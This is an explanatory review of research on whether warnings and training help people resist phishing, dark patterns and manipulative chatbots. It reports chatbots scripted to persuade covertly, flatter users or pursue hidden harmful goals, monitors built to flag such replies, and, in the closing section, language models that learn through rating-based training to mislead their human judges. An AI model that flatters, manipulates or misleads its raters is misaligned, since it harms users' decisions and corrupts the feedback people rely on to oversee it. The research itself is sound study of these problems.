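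Caution can't fully make up for poor detection because a phisher can keep trying. A suspicious judge with a d′ of 1.5 might miss only 11% of phishing emails. But if each miss is independent, ten phishing emails would have about a two-in-three chance of fooling that person at least once.

Indiscriminate suspicion also has drawbacks. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people encounter more true news than false, so a lesson that lowers trust in both could do more harm than good. For example, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham say that rejecting sound evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work can be more harmful than believing that 5G towers spread the disease. They also cite a study in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Warnings before a chatbot conversation may carry the same risk.

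### What suspicion does to AI feedback

Suppose raters accept or reject 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 are wrong. If their d′, a measure of discernment, is 1.5 and they have no bias toward accepting or rejecting, they accept about 696 of the 900 correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. If a course on AI errors makes them more suspicious but no more discerning, they might accept 539 correct answers and 11 wrong ones. They would reject 12 more wrong answers, but also 157 more correct ones.

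Training a model on those decisions penalizes many correct answers, especially those that look doubtful to the raters. A surprising answer is more likely to look doubtful than one that confirms what a rater already believes, so training could push the model away from telling people unwelcome or unfamiliar truths, a problem close to sycophancy. The raters' feedback would be worse in this respect even though they let fewer errors through.

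General suspicion has little effect, good or bad, when raters compare two answers, because a rater who is equally suspicious of both can still choose the one that looks better. But suspicion of a particular feature can bias the choice. If raters learn that a confident tone is a warning sign, they may choose the more hesitant answer even when the confident one is right, and training on those choices would then make the model hedge.

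An employer could find out whether a course makes raters discerning or only suspicious by testing them before and after it on both correct and wrong answers. Some of the correct answers should be surprising or confidently worded, because otherwise a rater who rejects correct answers of that kind could still do well on the test.

Even a course that passed this test might not keep working. In the inoculation experiments, nobody rewrote the false headlines to get around what people had just learned. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues warn that lessons built on specific warning signs can go out of date as misinformation changes, for example if its writers copy the language of true news. AI training could cause a similar change without anyone planning it. If raters mark down emotional language, the model will produce less of it in right and wrong answers alike, and raters will no longer be able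 to use it to spot the wrong ones. The misleading AI explanations that people trusted most in Fan and colleagues' experiment already had a neutral tone, so a rater looking for the emotional language that Bad News teaches people to notice would probably have missed them.

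## Warning people about persuasive and flattering chatbots

A course on AI errors takes time and reaches few people, but a chatbot company could show every user a warning at almost no cost. Two groups of researchers tested such warnings in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, a short text about AI persuasion roughly halved a chatbot's effect on people's political opinions. In the other, a banner about flattery made people trust a chatbot less but had no clear effect on how they judged their own behavior.

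### A warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges and then gave their opinion again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's minds. It argued against the person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

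Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasize one side of an issue. The control group read no warning.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers measured opinions by averaging the answers to four questions and a choice of which of two nonprofits should get a $100 donation. The warning reduced movement toward the chatbot's side by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced movement by 3.2 points, an effect just short of statistical significance. A third group was also told which way the chatbot would argue, in a line that included the words "the AI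 was instructed to persuade you". Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than the control group's, so telling people the direction added little or nothing.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% overall (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). In points, however, the average reduction was only 2.1, a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two results differ because the chatbots changed opinions much more on some topics than on others. The researchers got the 48% by calculating a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaging the percentages, while the 2.1 points probably come mostly from the larger housing experiment. The warnings clearly helped, but 48% is a rough estimate of how much.

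The warnings lowered people's general trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings were at least partly targeted. But people can report the same trust in AI as before and still dismiss a sound argument from a chatbot they have just been warned about. Every chatbot in these experiments was used to persuade, so the results can't show how a warning affects the way people treat accurate or balanced advice, a question the researchers leave to future work.

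*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result across 60 policy issues. People's opinions moved by about 13 points whether they saw no label or a label that only identified the chatbot as an AI. When they learned that its purpose was to persuade them, their opinions moved by 6.3 points. They also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

Conversations like these may be rare in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. A warning about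 political persuasion would therefore matter most for chatbots built to campaign, whereas flattery can turn up whenever a person asks for advice.

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a chatbot that sides with people in a personal conflict makes them less willing to repair it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues then tested whether a warning label could prevent this, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Their results cover 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example because they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the dispute over eight messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

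Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation, and the fourth saw no label. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another identified the chatbot as AI and said it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no label.

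| Measure | AI label | Flattery label | Flattery and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Within ±0.08 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Within ±0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Within ±0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Within ±0.08 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

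The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two flattery labels significantly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but their effects on the last two measures could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and may therefore give people a false sense of protection.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The strongest label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which is statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which is not, but the two effects are almost the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect had to be at least 0.15 to matter. The confidence intervals for the two flattery labels include reductions in people's belief that they were right of up to 0.19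 and 0.20, so the labels may have had a small but useful effect. The strongest label's interval for willingness to repair the conflict ends at 0.09, so a useful benefit is unlikely there.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot. No group talked to a more balanced one, so the researchers can't say what share of the flattery's effect a label removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill to protect minors from unsafe AI companions as examples of proposals that assume labels help people resist an AI's influence. The plain AI label did not help people do this in this experiment or on the 60 policy issues. However, the participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. It might help someone who thinks they are talking to a person.

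### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers measured the effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a reduction of 6.8 points was about 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions varied as much in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, their reductions of 1.8 to 3.5 points would be about 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations. The flattery labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand could detect such small effects because they asked for people's opinions both before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the dispute only afterward. Both teams may have found a small benefit, but only Orchinik and Rand could distinguish it from chance.

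Measurement can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the effect of 0.25 on the 60 policy issues is above the range of Ibrahim and colleagues' confidence intervals. The political warnings may have worked better because they described an intention. According to the theory of persuasion knowledge, people become more resistant once they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. The flattery banner described only a tendency of the chatbot, so it gave people no reason to suspect anyone's motives.

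But telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them doesn't always help. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one group read an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, which were labelled "Sponsored". The labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence on what people chose. The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which said only that models can be prompted to persuade, worked about as well as the version that gave this chatbot's goal.

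A more convincing explanation is that the political chatbot usually argued against what people already believed, while the flattering one agreed with them. A warning about the political chatbot gives people a reason to keep their opinion, but to resist the flattering one, they have to consider that they behaved badly. The topic alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

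Flattery may also work through feelings that a label doesn't change. People who saw the flattery labels felt just as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot as people who saw no label. Ibrahim and colleagues point to earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognized it as insincere. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it has happened to them.

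Placement could matter too, because Orchinik and Rand showed their warning before the conversation and Ibrahim and colleagues used a banner. People must have read the banner, since it changed their opinion of the chatbot, but they may have stopped noticing it by the eighth message. Researchers could test these explanations by using the same flattering chatbot with different warnings. For example, some people could read before the conversation that someone had instructed the chatbot to take their side, while others read the same words in a banner. Researchers could also use a chatbot that tells people they are wrong about their dispute, to test whether warnings work better against disagreement than against agreement.

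All of these warnings were new to the people who saw them. Neither team tested the effect of seeing the same text for a month, by which time people may have grown used to it, as they do to security warnings. A warning about hidden persuasion would also be a false alarm in most conversations.

A label that changes how paid raters see an answer could be useful in itself, because developers train models on their ratings. The strongest flattery label lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's responses by 0.14 standard deviations. But, as with general suspicion, lowering every rating equally would not train the model to flatter less. The label would help only if it lowered ratings of flattering answers more than ratings of honest ones, and the experiment could not test this because it had no honest chatbot.

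### When people also reject correct answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested people on both correct and wrong answers. They gave 36 high school seniors in Estonia eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong but looked plausible at first. About half of the students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, the mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction.

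The students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group. Their average rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the control group.

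There were too few students for these figures to prove that the text made their judgment worse. Puppart and Aru also excluded five participants who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text, which may have made it look more helpful than it was. They doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students should then have rejected more of its wrong answers too. Students did reject seven percentage points more of the wrong answers, and although the study was too small to show whether that increase was real, general suspicion remains a plausible explanation.

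Other research supports the concern that warnings can make people miss out on good advice. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. Although the researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on, telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

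Different teaching may help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of language models in a science task. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Their own text may have failed because the students already knew that ChatGPT makes errors. Students who read it did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did.

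Knowing that an answer might be wrong is also little use to someone who can't or won't check it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions they were asked. Paying them for accuracy raised their score from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% people scored without the AI. Payment had clearly helped people judge news headlines in the misinformation research, but here it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by using the model.

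### Noticing manipulation without help

A general warning leaves people to find the manipulation themselves. To see how well people could do this, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 for *The Siren Song of LLMs*. Participants read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible chatbot replies. One reply contained an LLM dark pattern, the researchers' term for a dark pattern that works through a chatbot's words, and the other answered the same request without it. The interviewer asked whether either reply seemed manipulative or deceptive.

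Of 34 participants, 31 noticed each of the two most obvious problems, a chatbot turning sexual with a 14-year-old and a chatbot promoting products nobody had asked about. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation. People tended to miss behavior they expected from a chatbot, such as politeness and agreement. In one scenario, the chatbot praised someone for stopping their medication, and a participant called the praise "heart-warming". She felt deceived once she considered the more responsible reply.

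On average, people recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. The paper also gives a higher figure, 83% of all comparisons. That figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the pattern, since in one place the paper counts 17 people as recognizing flattery and in another it counts 25.

Even the lower figure probably overstates how much people notice in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for manipulation or shows them a better reply for comparison. In the shopping experiment, only 22% of people whose chatbot promoted products without any warning reported noticing bias.

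People still preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases where they had recognized it, and in 8 of 25 cases of flattery. One participant saw the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". People who feel this way already recognize flattery, so a label pointing it out probably won't change their choice.

### Alerts during a conversation

Two prototypes from 2026 try to point out manipulation as it happens. The first, AI Watchdog, is an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects the chatbot flattering the user, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user didn't raise, or giving harmful advice. The alert names the suspected behavior and prompts the user to reconsider the reply.

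*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about chatbot manipulation with 150 people in five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use one of five manipulative patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. After each of those 10 replies, participants made a choice, such as whether to book the hotel the chatbot had praised. They could also flag any reply they thought manipulative. Two groups were briefed on the patterns beforehand, and two others saw alerts during the conversation.

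| What participants received | Steered choices followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss significantly reduced steered choices compared with no help. Half of the control group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbor, compared with 13% of those who saw these alerts. But the groups were small, and the experiment doesn't show that dismissable alerts are better than alerts that require a reply, because those two groups did not differ significantly.

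Here people's choices changed, although they did not flag more replies or report more awareness of manipulation. People who saw the flattery labels reported a lower opinion of the chatbot, but their judgment of the dispute did not clearly change. A developer who wants to know whether a warning protects people therefore needs to measure what they decide and can't rely on asking them what they noticed.

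The steered choices are an imperfect measure of harm, though. When the chatbot flattered someone, it gave a compliment and then made a suggestion. The researchers counted accepting the suggestion as giving in, even though it may have been a good one. The reported results also leave out the choices participants made after ordinary replies, so it is unclear whether the alerts made people reject more of everything the chatbot proposed.

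The second prototype, DISARM, gives more explanation than the first. After the chatbot's third reply, it displays a notice that the chatbot may be manipulative. It then adds a small tag, such as "emotional" or "social" pressure, to replies that use a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows how it may influence the reader and what hidden goal it may serve. The 12 people interviewed about an early version mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat but used the short tags, so the designers removed the panel.

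Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested DISARM with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward that goal. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who used DISARM also rated the chatbot much less ethical and less reliable, and were less willing to act on its advice.

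This is the largest benefit of any warning tested here, but the test favored DISARM. The chatbot had to choose its tactic and goal before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan, so they were never ordinary false alarms. Similarly, the warnings in Lain and colleagues' first phishing trial appeared only on simulated phishing emails. Users also learned which belief the chatbot was promoting, so some may have avoided endorsing it in the final survey to show that they had not been fooled. Everyone in the DISARM group received the notice, tags and explanations together, so the researchers can't tell which of them helped.

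Most users did not need to confront the chatbot to resist it. Of the 1,927 messages from the DISARM group, only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28% disputed its arguments or evidence. About 40% showed no resistance, although this count includes messages that people sent before the first notice. People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further toward its goal, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

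Outside an experiment, a monitor usually can't read the chatbot's plan and has to judge from the conversation. Smith and colleagues had another language model do this, and it agreed with human annotators hardly more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that people don't always agree on what counts as manipulation.

AI Watchdog did judge from the conversation, and it did better. In the group with dismissable alerts, it flagged about 87% of the scripted manipulative replies and about 23% of the others. About two-thirds of its alerts were therefore right, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If 1% of an ordinary chatbot's replies were manipulative, the same rates would produce about 230 alerts in every 1,000 replies. Only nine of those alerts would be right, so users would soon have good reason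 to ignore them.

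## Deceptive interfaces and users who try to resist them

A dark pattern can work without persuading anyone, so people who know what they want may still end up with something else. This makes dark patterns a hard test of the idea that people can protect themselves once they are on their guard.

### How much a screen can change

Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) provided the first public evidence of how well dark patterns work. Partway through a survey, the researchers told 1,963 Americans that an algorithm had found them especially concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had signed them up for an identity-theft protection plan that would be free at first and then have a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterward.

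One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. Their first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To refuse, they had to choose "Other options" and then click "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". A third group saw the same two screens, but those who still refused had to get through three more screens of text with ten-second countdowns. On a final prompt, clicking "No, cancel" kept the plan.

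| | Plain screen | Mild dark patterns | Aggressive dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | Not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild patterns more than doubled acceptance of the plan, and people hardly minded them, although they felt slightly less free to refuse. The aggressive patterns increased acceptance further but annoyed people. According to Strahilevitz's slides on the research, the bad mood came entirely from people who had declined the plan. A company that judged its page by complaints would therefore hear mostly from people who had declined.

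A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested dark patterns separately and in combination. For example, some people saw the price only in small gray print, while others read that 1,657 participants had already accepted or that only three memberships were left. Hidden information, obstruction and a trick question raised acceptance most, but pressure to act fast did not raise it.

The trick question, which came after people had made their choice, was whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes, which signed them up. Only half of those told the researchers that they had accepted, and the other half had signed up without realizing it.

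The price mattered much less. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% of people accepted the plan, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first month was free, and 74% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, so many may have ignored the price because they didn't expect to pay it. Strahilevitz thinks fewer would actually have canceled.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that dark patterns had a larger effect on less educated people. Among people with no more than a high school diploma, acceptance rose from 7.2% without dark patterns to 17.8% with them. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. Even with dark patterns, the less educated group accepted less often than the more educated one, so the result is no reason to think that education keeps people safe.

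### People told to protect their privacy

An acceptance rate doesn't show who made a mistake, because some people may have wanted the plan. It also doesn't show how well people would resist if they tried. Skeptics of regulation argue that motivated consumers can protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested that argument in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*

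Researchers built Air Studios, a mock streaming service with real movie titles and artwork, and recruited a sample of more than 1,700 people that resembled the US adult population to sign up as beta testers. During sign-up, participants made six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies, personalized ads or the sale of their data. The researchers told half of them to make the most privacy-protective choice every time and the other half to choose as they normally would.

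Some people saw a plain version of the site. Others saw a version that required extra clicks to refuse, made important information harder to see, preselected the less private option, made a choice confusing, or repeatedly prompted them to reconsider a refusal.

According to UChicago Computer Science, far fewer people agreed to targeted advertising on the plain version. Telling people to protect their privacy helped to some extent, but obstruction, visual interference, preselection and confusion still worked, even on people who had that goal and understood it. The experiment also produced the first published evidence that nagging works on its own. In University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns defeat such attempts at self-protection "for a large segment of the population". The patterns affected people of all incomes, ages and levels of education.

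For people told to protect their privacy, agreeing to share data was clearly a mistake, so this is stronger evidence of manipulation than a rise in sign-ups. But the instruction told them what to protect, not which tricks to expect, so it tested motivation more than knowledge. People protecting their privacy for their own reasons might also have tried harder.

Knowing the tricks would probably help more against some patterns than others. Preselection works on people who don't notice a ticked box, so greater care should help. Obstruction and nagging can work even on people who understand what the site is doing, because they may give in when refusing takes too long. Still, most people who saw an option to stop the sale of their data used it, and a substantial minority did so even when they had to get past dark patterns first.

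### Recognizing a dark pattern

*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people recognize dark patterns. The researchers showed 406 people in the UK ten screens, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each and asked them to describe anything that might influence their behavior. About 59% identified the pattern on at least five of the nine screens, and a quarter did so on seven or more.

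Some patterns were much easier to recognize than others. On a screen that pressed people to buy before a product sold out, 84% correctly identified the pattern, but only 16% fully identified the patterns on a screen that combined hidden information with a trick question. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, pressure to act fast did not raise acceptance, while hidden information and a trick question were among the most effective patterns. The two studies used different screens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may most easily recognize the patterns that influence them least.

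After explaining each pattern, the researchers asked people how likely it was to influence them. People who had recognized more patterns thought they were slightly less susceptible. Their total score, which could range from −18 to 18, was 0.58 points lower for each additional pattern recognized, or about five points lower for all nine. General awareness of manipulation made no difference on average. One participant wrote that on some sites "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

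These predictions people made about themselves may be wrong in either direction. Participants worried more about other people than about themselves, which suggests some underestimated their own risk. They may also see little reason to resist a pattern they like. About half recognized autoplay, where the next video starts by itself, and participants rated it both the most influential of the nine designs and the most acceptable.

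### Time to think and a chance to reconsider

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, in *The transaction test* (2026), measured how often dark patterns lead people to choose against their own preferences. They first asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much data protection was worth to them each month, on a scale that ended at "5 euros or more". Each person then chose between two entertainment packages with equivalent features, one of which offered a discount but sold their data to third parties. The researchers set the discount 2.50 euros below the value the person had given, so anyone who took it was choosing against their stated preference. People earned 5 euros for a choice that matched that preference and 50 cents for one that didn't.

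Some people saw a plain page. Others saw a page that hid the information about data behind three dots, added an emotional message, or combined that message with a picture chosen to suit their personality. The researchers paid some people to explain their choice, which encouraged them to take their time, and deducted money from others for every second they took. To test a possible protection, the researchers then showed some people who had seen a dark pattern a summary of their choice and required them to confirm or change it. The table shows how often people chose the wrong package.

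| Page | Paid to explain | Paid to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark pattern | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Dark pattern, then a chance to reconsider | 46.6% | 48.6% |

Hiding the information was the most harmful pattern, adding 12 percentage points to the error rate of people who had time to think. The chance to reconsider made no significant difference for any pattern, although the study could have missed an improvement of a few points. The summary showed people the package they had already chosen, which may have given them little reason to change their minds.

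Taking time helped, but less when there was a dark pattern. On the plain page, people who were paid to explain their choice were wrong 7.7 percentage points less often than people in a hurry. On pages with dark patterns, they were wrong only 3.6 points less often, so the dark patterns took away about half the benefit. The people paid to explain spent well over two minutes on the choice on average, compared with 24 seconds for those in a hurry.

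In another experiment, the researchers told people how much each feature was worth and paid them the value of the package they chose minus its price. Hiding information raised the error rate from 36% to 79%. They also tested two versions of a page with a colored button and emotional wording. The version promoting the worse package raised the error rate by 18 points, and the one promoting the better package lowered it by 15. Because people moved toward whichever package the page favored, the effect looks more like a change in response bias than in discrimination, in signal detection terms, much like the effect of Google's redesigned browser warning.

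People might learn to resist a design they see repeatedly. *Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier working paper by the same team, describes a laboratory experiment in which people made many choices between lotteries. They became more consistent with practice, but improved less when the page used an emotional appeal. Highlighting one option did not have this effect.

### A week of cookie banners

Most of these experiments used a single invented service, but in *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied people's own browsing. They asked Americans to install a browser extension that replaced cookie banners with one of six designs, chosen at random, across thousands of websites over a week. The extension carried out people's choices wherever it could, so the choices had real consequences.

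With the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time during ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject all" option behind another click reduced rejections by 9.4% on those visits and by 17.8% on sites the researchers asked people to visit. Visual tricks had much smaller effects. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and graying out the other options raised it by less than 2%.

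An earlier experiment also suggests that a visual trick may have little effect because people already accept almost every request. In the first of two studies in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) report that most of the 228 participants agreed to all of the cookie requests.

Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response during ordinary browsing, after accepting everything. About 52% of participants believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. Someone who closes a banner to protect their privacy may therefore be accepting cookies, and trying harder won't help unless they learn what the close button does.

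Seeing banners more often did not seem to change people's choices. The researchers limited banners to one every 10 minutes for half the participants and one every 60 minutes for the rest. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, a 2024 draft of the study, Farronato and colleagues report that the first group saw 76% more banners but made similar choices. However, both groups became more likely to close banners without choosing as the study went on. The experiment is therefore evidence against fatigue from more frequent banners over a single week, but not against a gradual loss of attention. Participants may also have already had years of practice at dismissing banners, in which case a few more would make little difference.

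Cookie banners take up time even when people's choices stay the same. Participants spent 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner, and Farronato and colleagues value that time at about $4 per person per week if every site had one. They estimate that replacing the common American design with a clear banner that accepted cookies by default would benefit people by 60 cents a week. Making the choice once in the browser would be worth $3.70 more than the best banner with a well-understood default. These figures depend on the researchers' model of what people want and on valuing time at $36 an hour, but the browser setting helps mainly because people would no longer have to answer the same question on every site.

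### How testing can produce dark patterns

Companies compare two versions of a page with A/B tests, which show each visitor one version at random. If a test counts only sign-ups, a visitor who misread the button counts the same as one who wanted the product, so repeated testing can produce a misleading page that nobody intended.

Suppose a company tested the three designs from Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment on 1,000 visitors each and got the same results. Counting visitors who left as refusals, it would get about 110 sign-ups from the plain page, 250 from the mild dark patterns and 370 from the aggressive ones. A team that looked only at sign-ups would choose the aggressive version. If it also looked at complaints and lost visitors, it might choose the mild version, but it would have little reason to return to the plain page. A team that responds to complaints would favor the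 dark patterns that people don't notice or don't mind.

The same thing can happen in small steps. If 35 changes each raised sign-ups by 2%, sign-ups would double, even if none of the changes looked like a trick to the person who approved it.

It is uncertain how often this happens, because companies rarely publish their tests. Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that dark patterns spread because private A/B tests show they are profitable. Cookie banners fit that explanation. Hiding an option was the most effective trick in Farronato and colleagues' experiment, and it is also the most common, appearing in 78.5% of banners by one count they cite. But a designer who set out to get more consent would probably choose the same trick.

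Testing also only selects among versions that somebody has made. A team might arrive at a gray "decline" button by trying out colors, but someone has to write "I don't care about protecting my data" before a test can show that it works. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the model itself produces the versions being rated, so nobody has to think of the trick first.

### Regulating the designer

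If testing alone can produce deceptive pages, a law that requires proof of intent will miss some of them. California's privacy law avoids this problem by defining a dark pattern partly by its "substantial effect" on people's autonomy or choices. Under the same law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Strahilevitz argues that laws should not require fraud either, because obstruction and nagging can work without any false statements.

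Strahilevitz favors a symmetry principle: a company can't make the choice it dislikes harder than the one it prefers. California already applied this to the sale of personal data by requiring that opting out take no more steps than opting back in. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in 2021 that canceling a subscription must be at least as easy as starting one. Strahilevitz would extend the principle to other patterns. A company that asks "Are you sure?" when someone refuses would have to ask the same when someone accepts. One that keeps asking people to turn on location tracking would have to ask those who had turned it on whether they wanted it off.

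Such rules are easy to check, because an inspector can count clicks without knowing what the designer intended or whether anyone was fooled. But complete symmetry would sometimes make a page worse, and Strahilevitz would still let companies put obstacles in front of options that few people want.

Regulators could also test how a design affects people's choices. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose using experiments like companies' own A/B tests to identify patterns manipulative enough to be unlawful. Bogliacino and colleagues object that a large effect doesn't prove harm. For example, if most customers would be better off with a new offer but tend to keep their old one out of habit, preselecting the new offer could raise sign-ups and reduce mistakes. They propose measuring whether a design makes people choose against their own preferences. This is a better measure of harm, but people's preferences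 are harder to measure than sign-ups.

In the United States, policymakers and courts rely largely on existing legal doctrine that rarely mentions dark patterns, according to research by Nousiainen and Perdomo Ortega described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2025). Penalties can still be large. The FTC required Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, to pay $245 million over designs that led to accidental purchases. In 2023 it sued Amazon, alleging that the company had deceptively enrolled millions of people in Prime and deliberately made the subscription hard to cancel. According to UChicago Computer Science, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and the settlement banned such practices.

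A settlement can compensate customers and stop one company's design, but it doesn't show whether dark patterns become less common elsewhere. Strahilevitz and colleagues are studying that question in California. In early results, they find that the state's rules are working, but companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing dark patterns that regulators did not anticipate. Strahilevitz helped write the rules, so an independent evaluation would be useful too. The state's privacy agency is still reviewing its requirements, and in May 2026 EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, urged it to keep dark patterns out of the privacy policies that companies must publish.

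Companies adapt to regulation much as phishers adapt to training. But a rule against hiding the option to refuse protects everyone who visits the page, including people who are tired or have never heard of dark patterns, whereas training has to work on each person separately.

Such a rule would be harder to write for a chatbot that flatters its users or promotes a product. An inspector can count the clicks on a web page because every visitor sees much the same screens, but a chatbot writes something new for each person. A regulator would probably have to sample many conversations and measure what people chose afterward, as Bogliacino and colleagues did with their packages.

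## Language models trained on human approval

Training on human ratings could reward a language model for tricks that nobody designed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training language models with RLHF, paying people to judge the answers, and counting how many wrong answers the judges approved.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

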